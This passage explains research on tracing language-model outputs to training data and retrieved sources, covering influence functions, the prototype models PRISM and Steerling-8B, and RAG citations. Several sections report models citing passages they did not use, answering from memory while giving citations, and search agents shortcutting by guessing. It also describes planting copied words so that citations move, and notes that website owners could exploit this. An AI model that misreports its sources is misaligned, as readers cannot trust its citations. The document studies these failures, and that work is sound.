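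Keyword search may therefore be good enough for finding a supporting citation, but like the shop's separate lookup, it doesn't examine the model. Some evidence suggests that influence scores do reflect what a model has learned. K-FAC usually found more sentences with the property for questions the model had learned to answer from those sentences than for other questions, although the difference was small for "himself" and "Which girls ran?".

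The subtraction also makes the test easier than normal use, where nobody supplies a matching wrong answer. Ranking by the correct sentence alone gave similar results for facts and for the "there" and "which" constructions, but much worse results for "himself" and "anymore".

Many of the sentences that missed the target were related to it. For instance, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". In the Wikipedia model, 66 percent of K-FAC's top ten for facts contained only one of the two names. About 22 percent were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues suspect that scaling the gradients gives a single name too much weight in a very short text. A user who asked why the model names Buenos Aires as Argentina's capital would learn little from that citation, even if such fragments helped the model associate the city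 with the country.

The design could not completely isolate the sources of facts. The Common Corpus model knew 113 of the facts that its corpus covered well enough to test. The filtered model still knew 61 of them, although the researchers had removed every sentence they found with both names and many with only one. The Wikipedia model still knew 398 of 659 after filtering. Influence scores had no clear target for the facts that the models still knew, so the published figures cover only the 52 and 261 that they lost.

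### Sentences that teach without containing the answer

Influence scores may be right despite a low recovery figure if related sentences also teach a model. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether related sentences have this effect by removing them and retraining. They trained five small language models on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and studied 15 grammatical constructions. For each construction, they ranked the sentences with EK-FAC, set aside those that contained the construction, and removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest.

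In every construction and every model, removing the sentences chosen by influence scores lowered accuracy more than removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing sentences chosen by BM25 also lowered accuracy less than removing those chosen by influence scores. When the influence-chosen sentences were removed, accuracy fell by a median of 11.4 points on the construction in question and by 0.3 points on the others. Since Dai and colleagues chose the sentences with one set of questions and measured accuracy with another, the result is good evidence that influence scores can find text a model learned from.

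It also shows why citations of training examples can be hard to interpret. For 14 of the 15 constructions, fewer than 19 percent of the 60,000 most influential sentences contained the construction. A faithful citation may therefore look irrelevant to a reader who doesn't know what the model learned from it.

### When the formula's assumptions fail

The derivation assumes that training has reached the lowest point of the loss, and that the loss curves upwards in every direction from there. Neural networks usually violate both conditions. Engineers stop training before it converges, and the loss is flat or curves downwards in some directions, so the inverse Hessian may not exist. Researchers can make the calculation work by adding a small amount of artificial curvature, but this changes the quantity they are estimating. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge earlier findings that influence functions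 for neural networks match the results of retraining poorly.

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) offers one reply, which is that the scores approximate how the trained model would respond to a change in an example's weight while staying close to its present state. This is called the proximal Bregman response function. Dai and colleagues interpret their scores this way, as the sensitivity of an existing model rather than a forecast of retraining. This supports a weaker claim for citations. A score may show the shop which old request its network is sensitive to now, but not whether the network would have approved the headphones without ever seeing that request. Grosse and colleagues tested their scores against the response function and left open how well it captures what happens in training.

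Other methods follow the training process step by step instead of looking only at the final weights. They don't assume that training has settled, but they can model the steps incorrectly. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, found that the largest error came from assuming the wrong optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Existing methods assumed a simple rule, but engineers train most modern models with AdamW, which also uses past gradients and gives each weight its own step size.

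Deng and colleagues compared estimated effects with true ones, which they obtained by leaving an example out of one training step and replaying the rest of training. They used rank correlation, which is 1 if both sets of effects put the examples in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. For GPT-2, accounting for the AdamW optimizer raised the correlation from 0.37–0.48 to 0.73–0.84, depending on the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps. For a version of Llama with a billion weights, it rose from 0.16–0.33 to 0.28–0.67. The remaining error grew with the learning rate and with the amount of training that followed the omitted example. On a small image network with the highest learning rate, the corrected method reached only 0.09.

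### Noise, groups and disagreement

Randomness in training is a problem even for exact leave-one-out retraining. Two models trained on the same data can differ in their starting weights and in the order of their examples, and one sentence among millions may affect the output less than these differences do. In Sindlinger and colleagues' "himself" test, 354 questions went from right to wrong after they filtered the corpus, but 103 went from wrong to right, and they have no clear explanation for the improvements. They trained each of the two models only once and on differently ordered data, so chance may account for part of the change in both directions.

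Experimenters can reduce the noise by holding the random choices fixed. Dai and colleagues gave each retrained model the same starting weights and data order as the original, and repeated the comparison with five sets of starting weights. Deng and colleagues replayed a single run. This makes the comparison fair, but an example that changed a decision in one training run might make no difference in another.

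Removing many examples together makes their effect easier to distinguish from noise, but it also makes the formula less accurate. In the four-number example, the formula predicts that removing 10 lowers the mean by 1.5 and that removing 3 raises it by 0.25. Together, these predictions put the mean at 2.75, but the mean of the remaining numbers, 1 and 2, is 1.5. The predicted change is half the real one because the formula still uses the curvature of the full dataset when half the data is gone. Neural networks also have the redundancy problem seen with the three identical headphone refunds, where removing any one had no effect. Sindlinger and colleagues deleted exact duplicates from Common Corpus partly for this reason.

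For a large dataset, it is often more useful to ask which group of examples influenced an output. Dai and colleagues' results show that influence scores can identify an effective group even if the individual scores are imprecise. But a group of 60,000 sentences is too large for anyone to read as a citation, and the top five may not be representative. Designers can shorten the list by computing influence over prototypes that each stand for many examples. This approach matters for language models such as PRISM and Steerling-8B.

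An auditor who changes methods may also get a different set of cited cases for the same output. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on five tasks and seven language models. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings from a separate model, or shared words. Scores agreed moderately between methods that used the same kind of information, but agreed little between methods that used different kinds, by an amount that depended on the task.

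Implementation details can matter almost as much. Sindlinger and colleagues compared versions of K-FAC and EK-FAC on only 16 questions per construction. Several versions ranked sentences almost identically. The rankings from one version, which processes many queries together, had correlations of only 0.20 to 0.75 with the others, though it recovered nearly as many relevant sentences in its top ten. Two versions can therefore find relevant text about equally well but select different sentences, which is a problem if the citation is supposed to identify the source of a particular decision.

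### Deleting an example or rewriting it

An overseer who finds a harmful training example will usually want to correct the model, and the formula suggests that removing the example or reducing its weight would help. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested this during fine-tuning, a later stage of training in which a language model learns from sample requests and responses. They used influence scores to choose 2.5 percent of the examples, then deleted them, doubled their weight or rewrote their responses.

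The main experiments concerned questions that a model should decline to answer because the answer is unknown or the premise is false. Across four models, deleting the chosen examples or doubling their weight had weak and unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses in those examples changed behaviour strongly, in the direction of the new responses.

Another experiment tested whether OLMo2-7B, an open language model, refused harmful requests. The table shows the model's scores on two safety tests, where higher is better. The examples "chosen by influence" are those whose influence scores predicted the strongest support for refusing.

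| Change to the examples | WildJailbreak, chosen by influence | WildJailbreak, random | HarmBench, chosen by influence | HarmBench, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.792 | 0.792 | 0.841 | 0.841 |
| Delete | 0.784 | 0.763 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double the weight | 0.779 | 0.793 | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite to encourage refusal | 0.880 | 0.795 | 0.859 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite to discourage refusal | 0.334 | 0.346 | 0.416 | 0.631 |

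Deleting examples that supposedly supported refusal should have lowered the scores, but deleting random examples lowered them more. Doubling the weight of the first group should have raised the scores but reduced them slightly. Rewriting examples to encourage or discourage refusal worked as intended, but the advantage over rewriting random examples was uneven. On WildJailbreak, rewriting random examples to discourage refusal did almost as much damage. Encouraging refusal also made the model refuse more harmless requests, and its score on XSTest, which tests for this, fell from 0.516 to 0.252.

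Luo and colleagues conclude that influence scores can identify good training examples to intervene on, even when deleting those examples does little. But their rewriting results don't confirm the formula, because a new response teaches the model something that the original example didn't contain. The deletion results are better evidence of whether the model relied on the cited examples, and they are discouraging.

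Luo and colleagues' results seem to conflict with those of Dai and colleagues, who also removed about 2.5 percent of the data and saw large effects. One possible reason is that Dai and colleagues trained their models from scratch, so the models were never trained on the removed sentences. Luo and colleagues started from models already trained on a great deal of text, which may have taught them much of the same behaviour. An overseer who deletes a cited example from the fine-tuning data therefore can't assume that the model has lost the behaviour the example taught.

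### Manipulated scores

People also have a reason to manipulate influence scores when money or blame depends on them. Some have proposed paying data suppliers according to how much their examples influenced a model. A company that trains the model and computes the scores could then favour a particular supplier.

Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024) showed in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* that a company can produce a model of similar accuracy in which a chosen example ranks as the most influential. On three image collections, this worked for 64, 88 and 74 percent of the examples they tried, and accuracy fell by no more than 3 percentage points. They used simple classifiers that took image features from an existing network, so the figures may not carry over to language models. They also proved that some examples' scores cannot be manipulated this way, whatever the model.

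Suppliers can also influence the scores without access to the company's training data. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) found in tests on image classification and text generation that small changes to the supplied data could inflate a supplier's payment either by 185 to 643 percent or to 185 to 643 percent of its original level. The paper describes the figures both ways. Even on the lower reading, the smallest effect nearly doubled the payment.

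Checking the arithmetic of the scores does not reveal either kind of manipulation, because the arithmetic can be correct in both cases. Yadav and colleagues note that an auditor would need the training pipeline or its logs to detect a model trained to produce particular scores. A supplier makes changes before training starts, so an auditor would also have to inspect the data.

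## PRISM and Steerling-8B, language models built to show related training text

Influence functions try to trace outputs to training data in models not designed for this. Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable language models, builds models that can display related training text with each output. *Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes PRISM, which splits every prediction into contributions from a few learned patterns and shows training passages that match each pattern. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a larger model with a tool that searches its training data for text similar to what the model has just written. Giang Nguyen and Julius Adebayo, the company's chief executive, co-wrote both papers, so the results for both models come from their developer.

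### How PRISM splits a prediction

A language model like PRISM writes one token at a time. At each position, its layers turn the preceding text into a hidden state, a list of numbers (1,600 in the largest PRISM model). A final matrix, *W*, turns the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Ley and colleagues keep this structure and add a bank of prototypes, each a list of the same length as the hidden state.

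The model measures the cosine similarity between the hidden state *z* and every prototype. This is 1 if two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The model sets negative similarities to zero and keeps only the highest few, such as 16 or 32. It multiplies each of these active prototypes *p* by its similarity *a* and adds up the results, which gives an approximation of the hidden state. Whatever the approximation misses is called the residual, *r*:

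*z* = *a*₁*p*₁ + *a*₂*p*₂ + … + *r*

Applying *W* to both sides splits the token scores in the same way:

scores = *Wz* = *a*₁*Wp*₁ + *a*₂*Wp*₂ + … + *Wr*

Each *Wp* is a fixed list with one score per token. If a prototype has a similarity of 0.5 and its list gives "help" a score of 6, the prototype adds 3 points to "help".

ProtoPNet has a separate weight for every pairing of a prototype with a species. *PRISM* (Ley and Adebayo, 2025) calculates that doing this with 2,000 prototypes and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would take 100 million extra weights. Reusing *W* avoids adding these weights.

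Training minimises four terms together. The first is the usual prediction error, which is high when the model gives the actual next token a low probability. The second is the squared size of the residual, which pushes the prototypes to account for as much of the hidden state as possible. The third pulls each prototype towards the most similar position in the current batch of training text, and the fourth pulls each position towards its most similar prototype.

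The third and fourth terms, which Ley and colleagues call clustering losses, tie prototypes to real text. On TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, adding them raised the average similarity between a prototype and the closest position in held-out text from 0.179 to 0.987. The prediction error barely changed, rising from 1.2435 to 1.2513. In one story where the next word was "cake", the prototype that contributed most favoured words such as "tiger", "gorilla" and "child" without the clustering losses, and "cake", "pastry" and "batter" with them.

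### From a sentence about Timmy to training passages

Ley and colleagues illustrate the display with an unfinished sentence about Timmy, who has learned that broken things can be fixed. The sentence stops after "with a little". The model's likely continuations are "help", "bit", "glue", "love" and "patience". The paper describes four of the sixteen active prototypes.

| Prototype | Pattern | Words it supports |
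|---|---|---|
| P605 | Idioms and set phrases | bit |
| P76 | Practical action | help, work, fix |
| P884 | Repair in an abstract sense | love, care, kindness, effort, creativity |
| P497 | Social support | help, love, patience |

The score for "help" therefore comes mainly from P76 and P497, and the score for "bit" from P605. The display then lists training passages for each prototype. For P884, these are about care and love, effort, and creativity. A program finds the passages by reading through the training text and recording where each prototype is most active. Ley and Adebayo report that the best matches improve little after the program has read about 1 percent of the data.

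These passages show what kind of text the sentence resembled, which is different from showing the source of a fact. In a larger model trained on web pages, one prototype is highly active after the words "the Great Depression, which lasted until America entered World War II in". The tokens it favours most are, in order, 1945, 1941, 1944, 1939 and 1940. It raises the probability of wartime years but ranks 1945 above the correct 1941, so the correct answer has to come from other prototypes or the residual. A reader who wants to know where the model learned "1941" would learn little from this prototype's passages. Ley and Adebayo estimate that slightly more than half of the 16,384 prototypes in their largest model deal with word forms and grammar.

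### The cost in quality

Ley and colleagues trained ordinary GPT-style models and PRISM models on the same 10 billion tokens. The table shows the models' perplexity and their average accuracy on seven multiple-choice and yes/no tests. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Size and training text | Perplexity, ordinary | Perplexity, PRISM | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, PRISM |
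|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million weights, FineWeb-Edu | 21.45 | 23.56 | 44.23 | 42.91 |
| 350 million, FineWeb-Edu | 17.83 | 20.22 | 46.20 | 44.88 |
| 760 million, FineWeb-Edu | 16.18 | 18.38 | 47.35 | 45.22 |
| 1.6 billion, FineWeb-Edu | 15.24 | 15.96 | 48.89 | 48.95 |
| 1.6 billion, Nemotron-CC | 15.50 | 17.90 | 49.67 | 47.32 |

Accuracy fell by at most 2.35 percentage points, but this understates the loss. On WinoGrande, a test with two possible answers, all ten models scored between 49.9 and 52.5 percent, which is close to guessing. The models differ more clearly in perplexity, which was 10 to 14 percent higher for PRISM at the three smaller sizes.

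The largest FineWeb-Edu model did much better, but it came from a later run with twice as many prototypes and far fewer of them active at once, so its size may not be the reason. On Nemotron-CC, another collection of web text, the gap at the same size was 15 percent, and PRISM needed 50 billion tokens to match the ordinary model's results at 10 billion. The extra computation is small by comparison, since the largest PRISM model trained at 97 percent of the ordinary model's speed.

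### Whether the prediction depends on the prototypes

Ley and colleagues removed each part of the sum in turn from a TinyStories model. The prediction error rose by 8.08 without the prototypes and by 0.64 without the residual. The prototypes therefore contribute most of the prediction, although an increase of 0.64 still nearly doubles perplexity.

The same test on the model trained without clustering gave almost the same results, 7.92 and 0.61, even though that model's prototypes hardly resembled any real text. So a prototype can affect the prediction even if the passages shown for it don't help explain it. The evidence that the passages are relevant comes from the similarity scores and from reading examples, not from the removal test.

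The equation also holds for any set of prototypes, because the residual is the part of the score they don't account for. Suppose "help" has a score of 9, with 5 points from P76, 3 from P497 and 1 from the residual. If an engineer replaced P76 with a prototype that contributed 2 points, the residual would rise to 4 and the total would still be 9. Changing a prototype changes the score in ProtoPNet, but in a trained PRISM model it changes only the breakdown, unless the engineer holds the residual fixed, as Ley and colleagues do in their interventions.

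The prototypes affect the model's behaviour during training, when the extra terms push the hidden states into a form that a few prototypes can rebuild. In the TinyStories model, 94 percent of the positive support for the actual next token came from prototypes. When Ley and colleagues added prototypes to an ordinary, already trained model, the share was between 60 and 72 percent, and the prototypes stayed much further from real text. An operator could still replace an embarrassing prototype after training without changing the output, but an auditor could detect this by checking whether the residual had grown.

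### Why PRISM cites a neighbourhood

PRISM has no projection step, so its prototypes are never exact copies of a training position. Ley and colleagues left the step out because a position in a text has only one recorded next token, while the model has to predict a range of plausible ones. They treat each prototype as the centre of a cluster. In their larger models, the average similarity between a prototype and the closest text position was between 0.94 and 1.00. However, no single passage around a prototype is the case that the model used, and deleting one might barely move the centre.

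Ley and Adebayo had made a bolder claim in 2025, writing that every score "can be faithfully traced back to these clusters". They suggested that a medical answer might draw 60 percent from a prototype based on peer-reviewed abstracts. Their formula for such percentages weights each prototype by its similarity to the hidden state, which is the same for every candidate word. A prototype that lowered the chosen word's score would therefore count as much as an equally similar one that raised it. The contributions in the scoring equation are a better guide because they are specific to each word.

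PRISM also doesn't explain how the earlier layers arrived at the hidden state. For Timmy's sentence, the display shows that a social-support prototype was active, but not what in the story activated it. Ley and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and propose adding prototypes to earlier layers. They also note that PRISM attributes single tokens rather than whole claims or documents, and that they have not compared its attributions with the results of retraining. Retraining with some data removed could change both the prototypes and the layers that determine which of them become active.

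### Faster influence scores

Ley and colleagues rank individual training passages by influence scores calculated within the prototype layer. They estimate how each training position would shift the prototypes and how that shift would affect the prediction. They hold the residual fixed because it would otherwise cancel the effect.

They also treat the choice of active prototypes as fixed, so each position can affect only the few prototypes it activates. The system can therefore store a short record of every position in advance instead of computing its gradient for each query. On TinyStories, with a model of 124 million weights, scoring from these records was 470 times faster than EK-FAC on the same hardware. Scoring without them was about twice as fast as EK-FAC, so nearly all of the gain comes from preparing the records in advance.

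The fast version also simplifies the Hessian by treating each prototype's curvature separately. It kept roughly 80 percent of the passages that the full calculation within the prototype layer ranked in the top 5 percent. Clustering makes this simplification more reasonable because it weakens the coupling between prototypes. The matrix that describes this coupling has a condition number, which measures how much errors can grow when the matrix is inverted. That number fell from about 62 million without clustering to 456 with the strongest clustering.

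Ley and colleagues report that, on five varied queries, their rankings overlap substantially with those of EK-FAC, which they treat as a strong reference but not as the truth. Some overlap is expected because both methods use gradients, as Schoenegger and Roth's comparison showed. PRISM's scores also leave out what a training passage taught the earlier layers. In the largest model, the prototypes increase the number of weights by only 1.7 percent.

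### Suppressing and correcting prototypes

An overseer might want to change a prototype's influence as well as read its passages. Ley and colleagues tried to stop a PRISM model from writing sexual content. They used a keyword list to flag 86 of its 16,384 prototypes, then subtracted five times those prototypes' contributions from the token scores as the model wrote. Another language model graded 50,000 pairs of outputs, with and without the change, from 0 (little or no sexual content) to 2 (substantial).

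The average grade fell from 0.668 to 0.154. None of the 555 outputs that had scored 2 kept that score, and 475 dropped to 0. Average writing quality barely changed, going from 1.010 to 1.003 out of 2, though it got much worse when the researchers subtracted 20 times the contributions. The change was also imprecise. Of the 17,170 outputs that had scored 0, 2,060 scored higher afterwards, and some of the flagged prototypes represented general language about gender.

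This is good evidence that prototypes can steer a model, but weak evidence about which training text caused the original behaviour. The intervention removed each contribution five times, whereas an ablation would remove it once. It also used the output's similarity to all 86 prototypes, including those not active in the prediction. Ley and colleagues describe it as "effectively removing the impact of given data subsets". That goes too far, because the earlier layers keep whatever they learned from that text.

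A gentler intervention adjusted the active prototypes for a particular test, using that test's training questions. It raised accuracy by an average of 2.72 points on four multiple-choice tests, but brought no consistent gain on tests with two possible answers. One question asked what an incandescent bulb produces more of than an LED that gives similar light. The model first chose "white light". The correction weakened a prototype for colours and strengthened two for electricity and heat, and the answer changed to "heat". Training passages for the strengthened prototypes explain that incandescent bulbs turn much of their electricity into heat. These passages support the new answer, and the prototypes they illustrate helped produce it, but the model didn't consult the passages themselves.

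### Steerling-8B and similarity search

Steerling-8B has 8 billion weights and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. It is a diffusion language model, which fills in several blank positions at a time instead of always writing the next token. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a summary with the same title as the technical report, reports that the model averaged 51.6 percent on seven tests. Six other open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, averaged between 48.2 and 67.3 percent.

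Like PRISM, Steerling-8B splits each token's score into a sum, but the parts are concepts instead of prototypes. About 33,000 concepts have names, such as Mediterranean cuisine, and the model found roughly 100,000 more by itself. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the post that announced the model, reports that concepts account for more than 84 percent of the contribution to token scores, and a residual accounts for the rest. The sum shows which concepts raised a token's score, but it doesn't point to any training text.

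A separate process produces the citations. The system runs a passage the model has written back through the model and averages the hidden states into a list of 4,096 numbers. A small network converts this list into an embedding of 1,024 numbers. The system then searches an index of about 11 billion training passages and returns those with the most similar embeddings.

Madsen and colleagues state that this measures "similarity not causation". They describe the method as a proxy for influence, not a faithful account of it, and use it because calculating influence functions is impractical for a model and dataset of this size. In its earlier announcement, the company had promised to trace outputs to training data that "drove the output", but in its later summary it refers to data that the output "resembles".

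Madsen and colleagues want the search to reflect how Steerling-8B itself represents text, and they argue that using the same encoder for search and prediction guarantees this. In the working system, however, the search measures similarity to embeddings that a different model computed for the index. The small network learns to predict the embedding that this other model would give to the same passage. If it did so perfectly, the search would return the same results as giving the passage directly to the other model. Steerling-8B's hidden states would then make no difference, and a person who wrote the same passage would get the same citations.

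Madsen and colleagues tested the search with 1,000 passages from the index, and it returned the original passage among the top ten results 96.8 percent of the time. This shows that compressing each embedding from 4,096 bytes to 64 barely harms the search. The test doesn't show whether the small network converts Steerling-8B's outputs well, or whether the cited passages influenced them. Outsiders can't easily check either, because Guide Labs left training-data attribution out of the public software package and asks interested users to get in touch.

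The difference between the two designs would matter to the refund shop. Suppose a model like PRISM writes "Your refund has been approved". The supervisor could see which prototypes raised the score of "approved", and by how much, and could subtract one to see whether the next word changed. But the passages shown might come from both approval and refusal letters that share the phrase "your refund has been", and the earlier layers might have settled the outcome before the model reached that word. So she could not name any of those letters as the precedent for the decision.

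A search like Steerling-8B's would show her old letters that resemble the new one. These could help her spot copied text or an earlier ruling that conflicts with the reply. As with the shop's separate lookup, deleting a letter would change only the list, so an operator could easily hide an awkward source. If the approval was a mistake, the search could still return mostly approvals, because they read like the letter she is checking. That would make the mistake look like normal practice.

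## Question answering with retrieved documents and citations added afterwards

Steerling-8B's search runs after the model finishes writing. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) usually runs the search first, so the model can use the passages it cites, though it may still answer from memory.

### From question to citation

A RAG system splits its documents into short passages and indexes them. For each question, a search step ranks the passages, often with the keyword formula BM25, and a slower model may reorder the best results. The system then gives the question and the top few passages to the language model. Wallat and colleagues, for example, split Wikipedia into passages of 100 tokens, used BM25 to pick the best 30 for each question, reordered them with a neural ranking model, and kept the top five.

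Some systems search for matching sources after the model has finished its answer. Wallat and colleagues consider such citations unfaithful by design, like those from the refund shop's separate lookup. Other systems have the model mark its own sources, which could be faithful but isn't guaranteed to be. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of methods that draw on outside sources, reports that 58 percent retrieve before writing and 18 percent retrieve afterwards.

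Command R+, a model with 104 billion weights from the company Cohere, marks its own sources. Its documentation, Cohere Labs' *c4ai-command-r-plus*, gives an example in which a user asks for the biggest penguin in the world. Passage 0 states that emperor penguins are the tallest, at up to 122 cm, and passage 1 that they live only in Antarctica. By default, the model writes four things in order:

1. a list of relevant passages (0 and 1)
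2. a list of passages to cite (0 and 1)
3. an answer without citations, which names the emperor penguin and gives its height and home
4. the same answer with marks that link "tallest" and the height to passage 0, and Antarctica to passage 1

The model chooses its sources before it answers but links them to particular words only after the answer is complete. The format does not require the facts in step 3 to come from the passages listed in step 2.

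Cohere calls this mode "accurate", referring to how well the citation marks line up with the text. It also offers a "fast" mode, in which the model inserts the marks as it writes. "Accurate" is still the default in Cohere's *RAG Citations*, which covers newer models. That page describes fast citations as appearing "at the exact moment the model uses a particular piece of external context", but offers no evidence that the model is using the passage at that moment.

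Adding citations after drafting an answer can produce better references. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared this approach with citing while writing on several collections. On ALCE, a set of general questions, the most advanced method for citing after a draft included 75 percent of the reference citations, against 37 percent for the most advanced method for citing while writing. On the fact-checking collection FEVER, citing while writing scored higher for correctness, 94 percent against 75 percent. The methods differed in more than timing, and both measures concern whether the cited documents support the answer, not whether the model relied on them.

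### Moving a citation with four words

If a citation reflects where an answer came from, adding a few stray words to a different passage shouldn't move it. Wallat and colleagues built a test on this idea to detect post-rationalisation, as in their Berlin example. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion weights, and give this example:

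1. The model reads five passages and a question about who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It answers Heath Ledger and cites passage 1, from an article about Ledger that mentions the role.
2. The researchers copy four words of the answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of passage 4. This passage summarises the plot of a Batman cartoon and mentions neither Ledger nor the film.
3. The model reads the altered passages and gives the same answer, but now cites passage 4. Passage 1 is still in its input.

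Wallat and colleagues had run their version on Command R+ with Natural Questions, a set of real users' questions that Wikipedia can answer. The citation moved 57 percent of the time when they planted the words in a passage that the model had judged relevant but not cited. It moved 55 percent of the time when the model had cited the passage for something else, and 12 percent of the time when the passage was random. They counted only the 63 to 70 percent of answers in which the original statement reappeared.

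### Why the test needs a control

These percentages may include times when the model would have cited the altered passage anyway, so Khan and Bhuyan ran the test with and without the planted words and subtracted one rate from the other.

The control matters most for passages that the model has already cited for another sentence. Suppose an answer cites passage 2 in its first sentence and passage 3 in its second. The researchers plant words from the first sentence in passage 3, and the new answer cites passage 3. If they count citations anywhere in the answer, the planting seems to have worked, even though the model already cited passage 3. On NQ, Khan and Bhuyan's base model cited the planted passage in 58 of 69 such cases, or 84 percent. It cited the same passage in all 69 without the planted words, so planting lowered the rate. When they looked only at the sentence that supplied the words,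 the citation moved to the planted passage in 9 of the 69 cases, compared with none in the control.

Their main measure uses retrieved passages that the answer didn't cite. Removing the planted words restores the original input. Because the model always picks the most probable next token, it then repeats its original answer, so the control rate is zero by design. The researchers had to measure the control rate for passages taken from unrelated questions, and the model cited such a passage without the planted words in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

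The control also shows a problem with counting only answers in which the original statement reappears. Even with nothing planted, the four words reappeared in 60 to 74 percent of answers, because the model had originally written them. Khan and Bhuyan therefore kept all cases and matched each original sentence to the most similar new one.

### Search agents trained on correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan tested whether training a model to search and answer correctly also improves its citations. They compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, three search agents that other researchers had trained from it by reinforcement learning. The training rewards an agent when its final answer matches a reference answer. R-Search's training also rewards steps in its search, but none of the three agents is rewarded for citing the passage it used.

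The researchers turned off the agents' search and gave all four models the same five passages and the same instructions, including an instruction to give one citation per sentence. They used about 500 questions from each of four collections. NQ, QAMPARI (questions with several answers) and HAGRID draw on Wikipedia, while RAGTruth uses web pages. The table shows how often the citation moved to the planted passage.

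| Collection | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 52 of 371 (14.0%) | 36 of 281 (12.8%) | 50 of 355 (14.1%) | 57 of 387 (14.7%) |
| QAMPARI | 29 of 319 (9.1%) | 38 of 283 (13.4%) | 25 of 332 (7.5%) | 43 of 352 (12.2%) |
| HAGRID | 64 of 433 (14.8%) | 53 of 383 (13.8%) | 59 of 434 (13.6%) | 80 of 430 (18.6%) |
| RAGTruth | 25 of 864 (2.9%) | 29 of 699 (4.1%) | 30 of 823 (3.6%) | 52 of 879 (5.9%) |

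Search-R1 and ReSearch showed no clear difference from the base model on any collection. R-Search had a higher rate on all four, but the difference was statistically significant only on RAGTruth, at 3.0 percentage points. That difference was no longer significant when the researchers used passages from unrelated questions or counted citations anywhere in the answer.

The study had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 7 points. That rules out a large improvement, but not a smaller one that would still be useful. On NQ, a drop of 7 points would have halved the base model's rate, so the study could easily have missed an agent that moved its citations a quarter less often than the base model.

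The agents had also learned to search over several rounds, so under the study's unfamiliar conditions some may have declined to answer where they would normally have searched again. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 52 percent of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37 percent for the base model, so their results in the table are based on partly different questions. The study also can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of any further training on search data.

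Two papers suggest that the missing incentive to rely on evidence also matters when agents run their own searches, although neither examines where the agents put their citations. *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (2026) argues that rewarding only the final answer can make agents more accurate without basing more of their answers on the evidence they find. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) reports that medical agents trained this way learn the shortcut of retrieving evidence and then guessing from memory.

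### What a moved citation means

Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven on Wikipedia questions is unfaithful. Wallat and colleagues describe up to 57 percent of citations as post-rationalised. The test measures how often a citation follows copied words, so it doesn't support either figure.

The Ledger example shows how the true share of unfaithful citations could be higher or lower than the measured rate. Suppose the model took the name from passage 1 and then placed its citation by looking for matching words. The original citation was faithful, but the planted words could still move it, and the test would then count it as unfaithful. Now suppose the model knew the name from training and cited passage 1 because it matched. That citation was unfaithful, but it might stay on passage 1 after the planting, since an article about Ledger is a better match than four stray words.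 The test would then miss it, so a citation that stays put isn't necessarily faithful.

A moved citation shows that copied wording can determine which source a model names, even when a better source is available. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge a more innocent explanation, which is that citing the altered passage could count as following instructions. They had told the model to answer only from the passages, and after the planting, the altered passage did contain part of its answer. They didn't check by hand how often this explanation fits. They also always planted the words at the end of a passage, so a preference for text in that position could have affected the results.

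Website owners could use the same trick to attract citations. They could ask a model a question, copy part of its answer onto their own page and wait for the search step to retrieve that page. A complete sentence might work better than the crude planted words in these experiments. A reader who opened the page would find the answer's wording there and might take it as confirmation.

### Changing the fact instead of copying the words

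Researchers can test whether an answer came from the passages by changing a fact in them. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, looked for a value, typically a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages. They replaced it throughout the passages with a false one and asked the question again. A model that gives the false value has followed the passages, while one that repeats the original value has answered from memory.

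Across six open models, between 1.2 and 15.7 percent of the classifiable answers came from memory. The rate was 8.2 percent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the base model in Khan and Bhuyan's study. In the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, 89 to 100 percent of the answers from memory still carried a citation, although no passage still contained the date. This test gives stronger evidence than the planting test that models cite sources they did not use, because it checks where the answer itself came from.

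The rate depends on how believable the false date is. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it was 4.6 percent when the researchers shifted dates by 2 to 5 years, and 16.3 percent when they shifted them by 120 to 200 years. A model that normally relies on the passage may not do so when the date is absurd. In about a quarter of its cases, the largest Qwen model, with 14 billion weights, gave both the date in the passage and the one it had learned in training, and added that the source seemed wrong.

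The test also provides little evidence about cases where the model's memory and the passage agree. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could give the right value without any passages for 220 of the claims, and it followed the altered passage in 191 of them. With unaltered passages, the right value could have come from either memory or the passage, much as any one of the three identical headphone refunds was enough for an approval.

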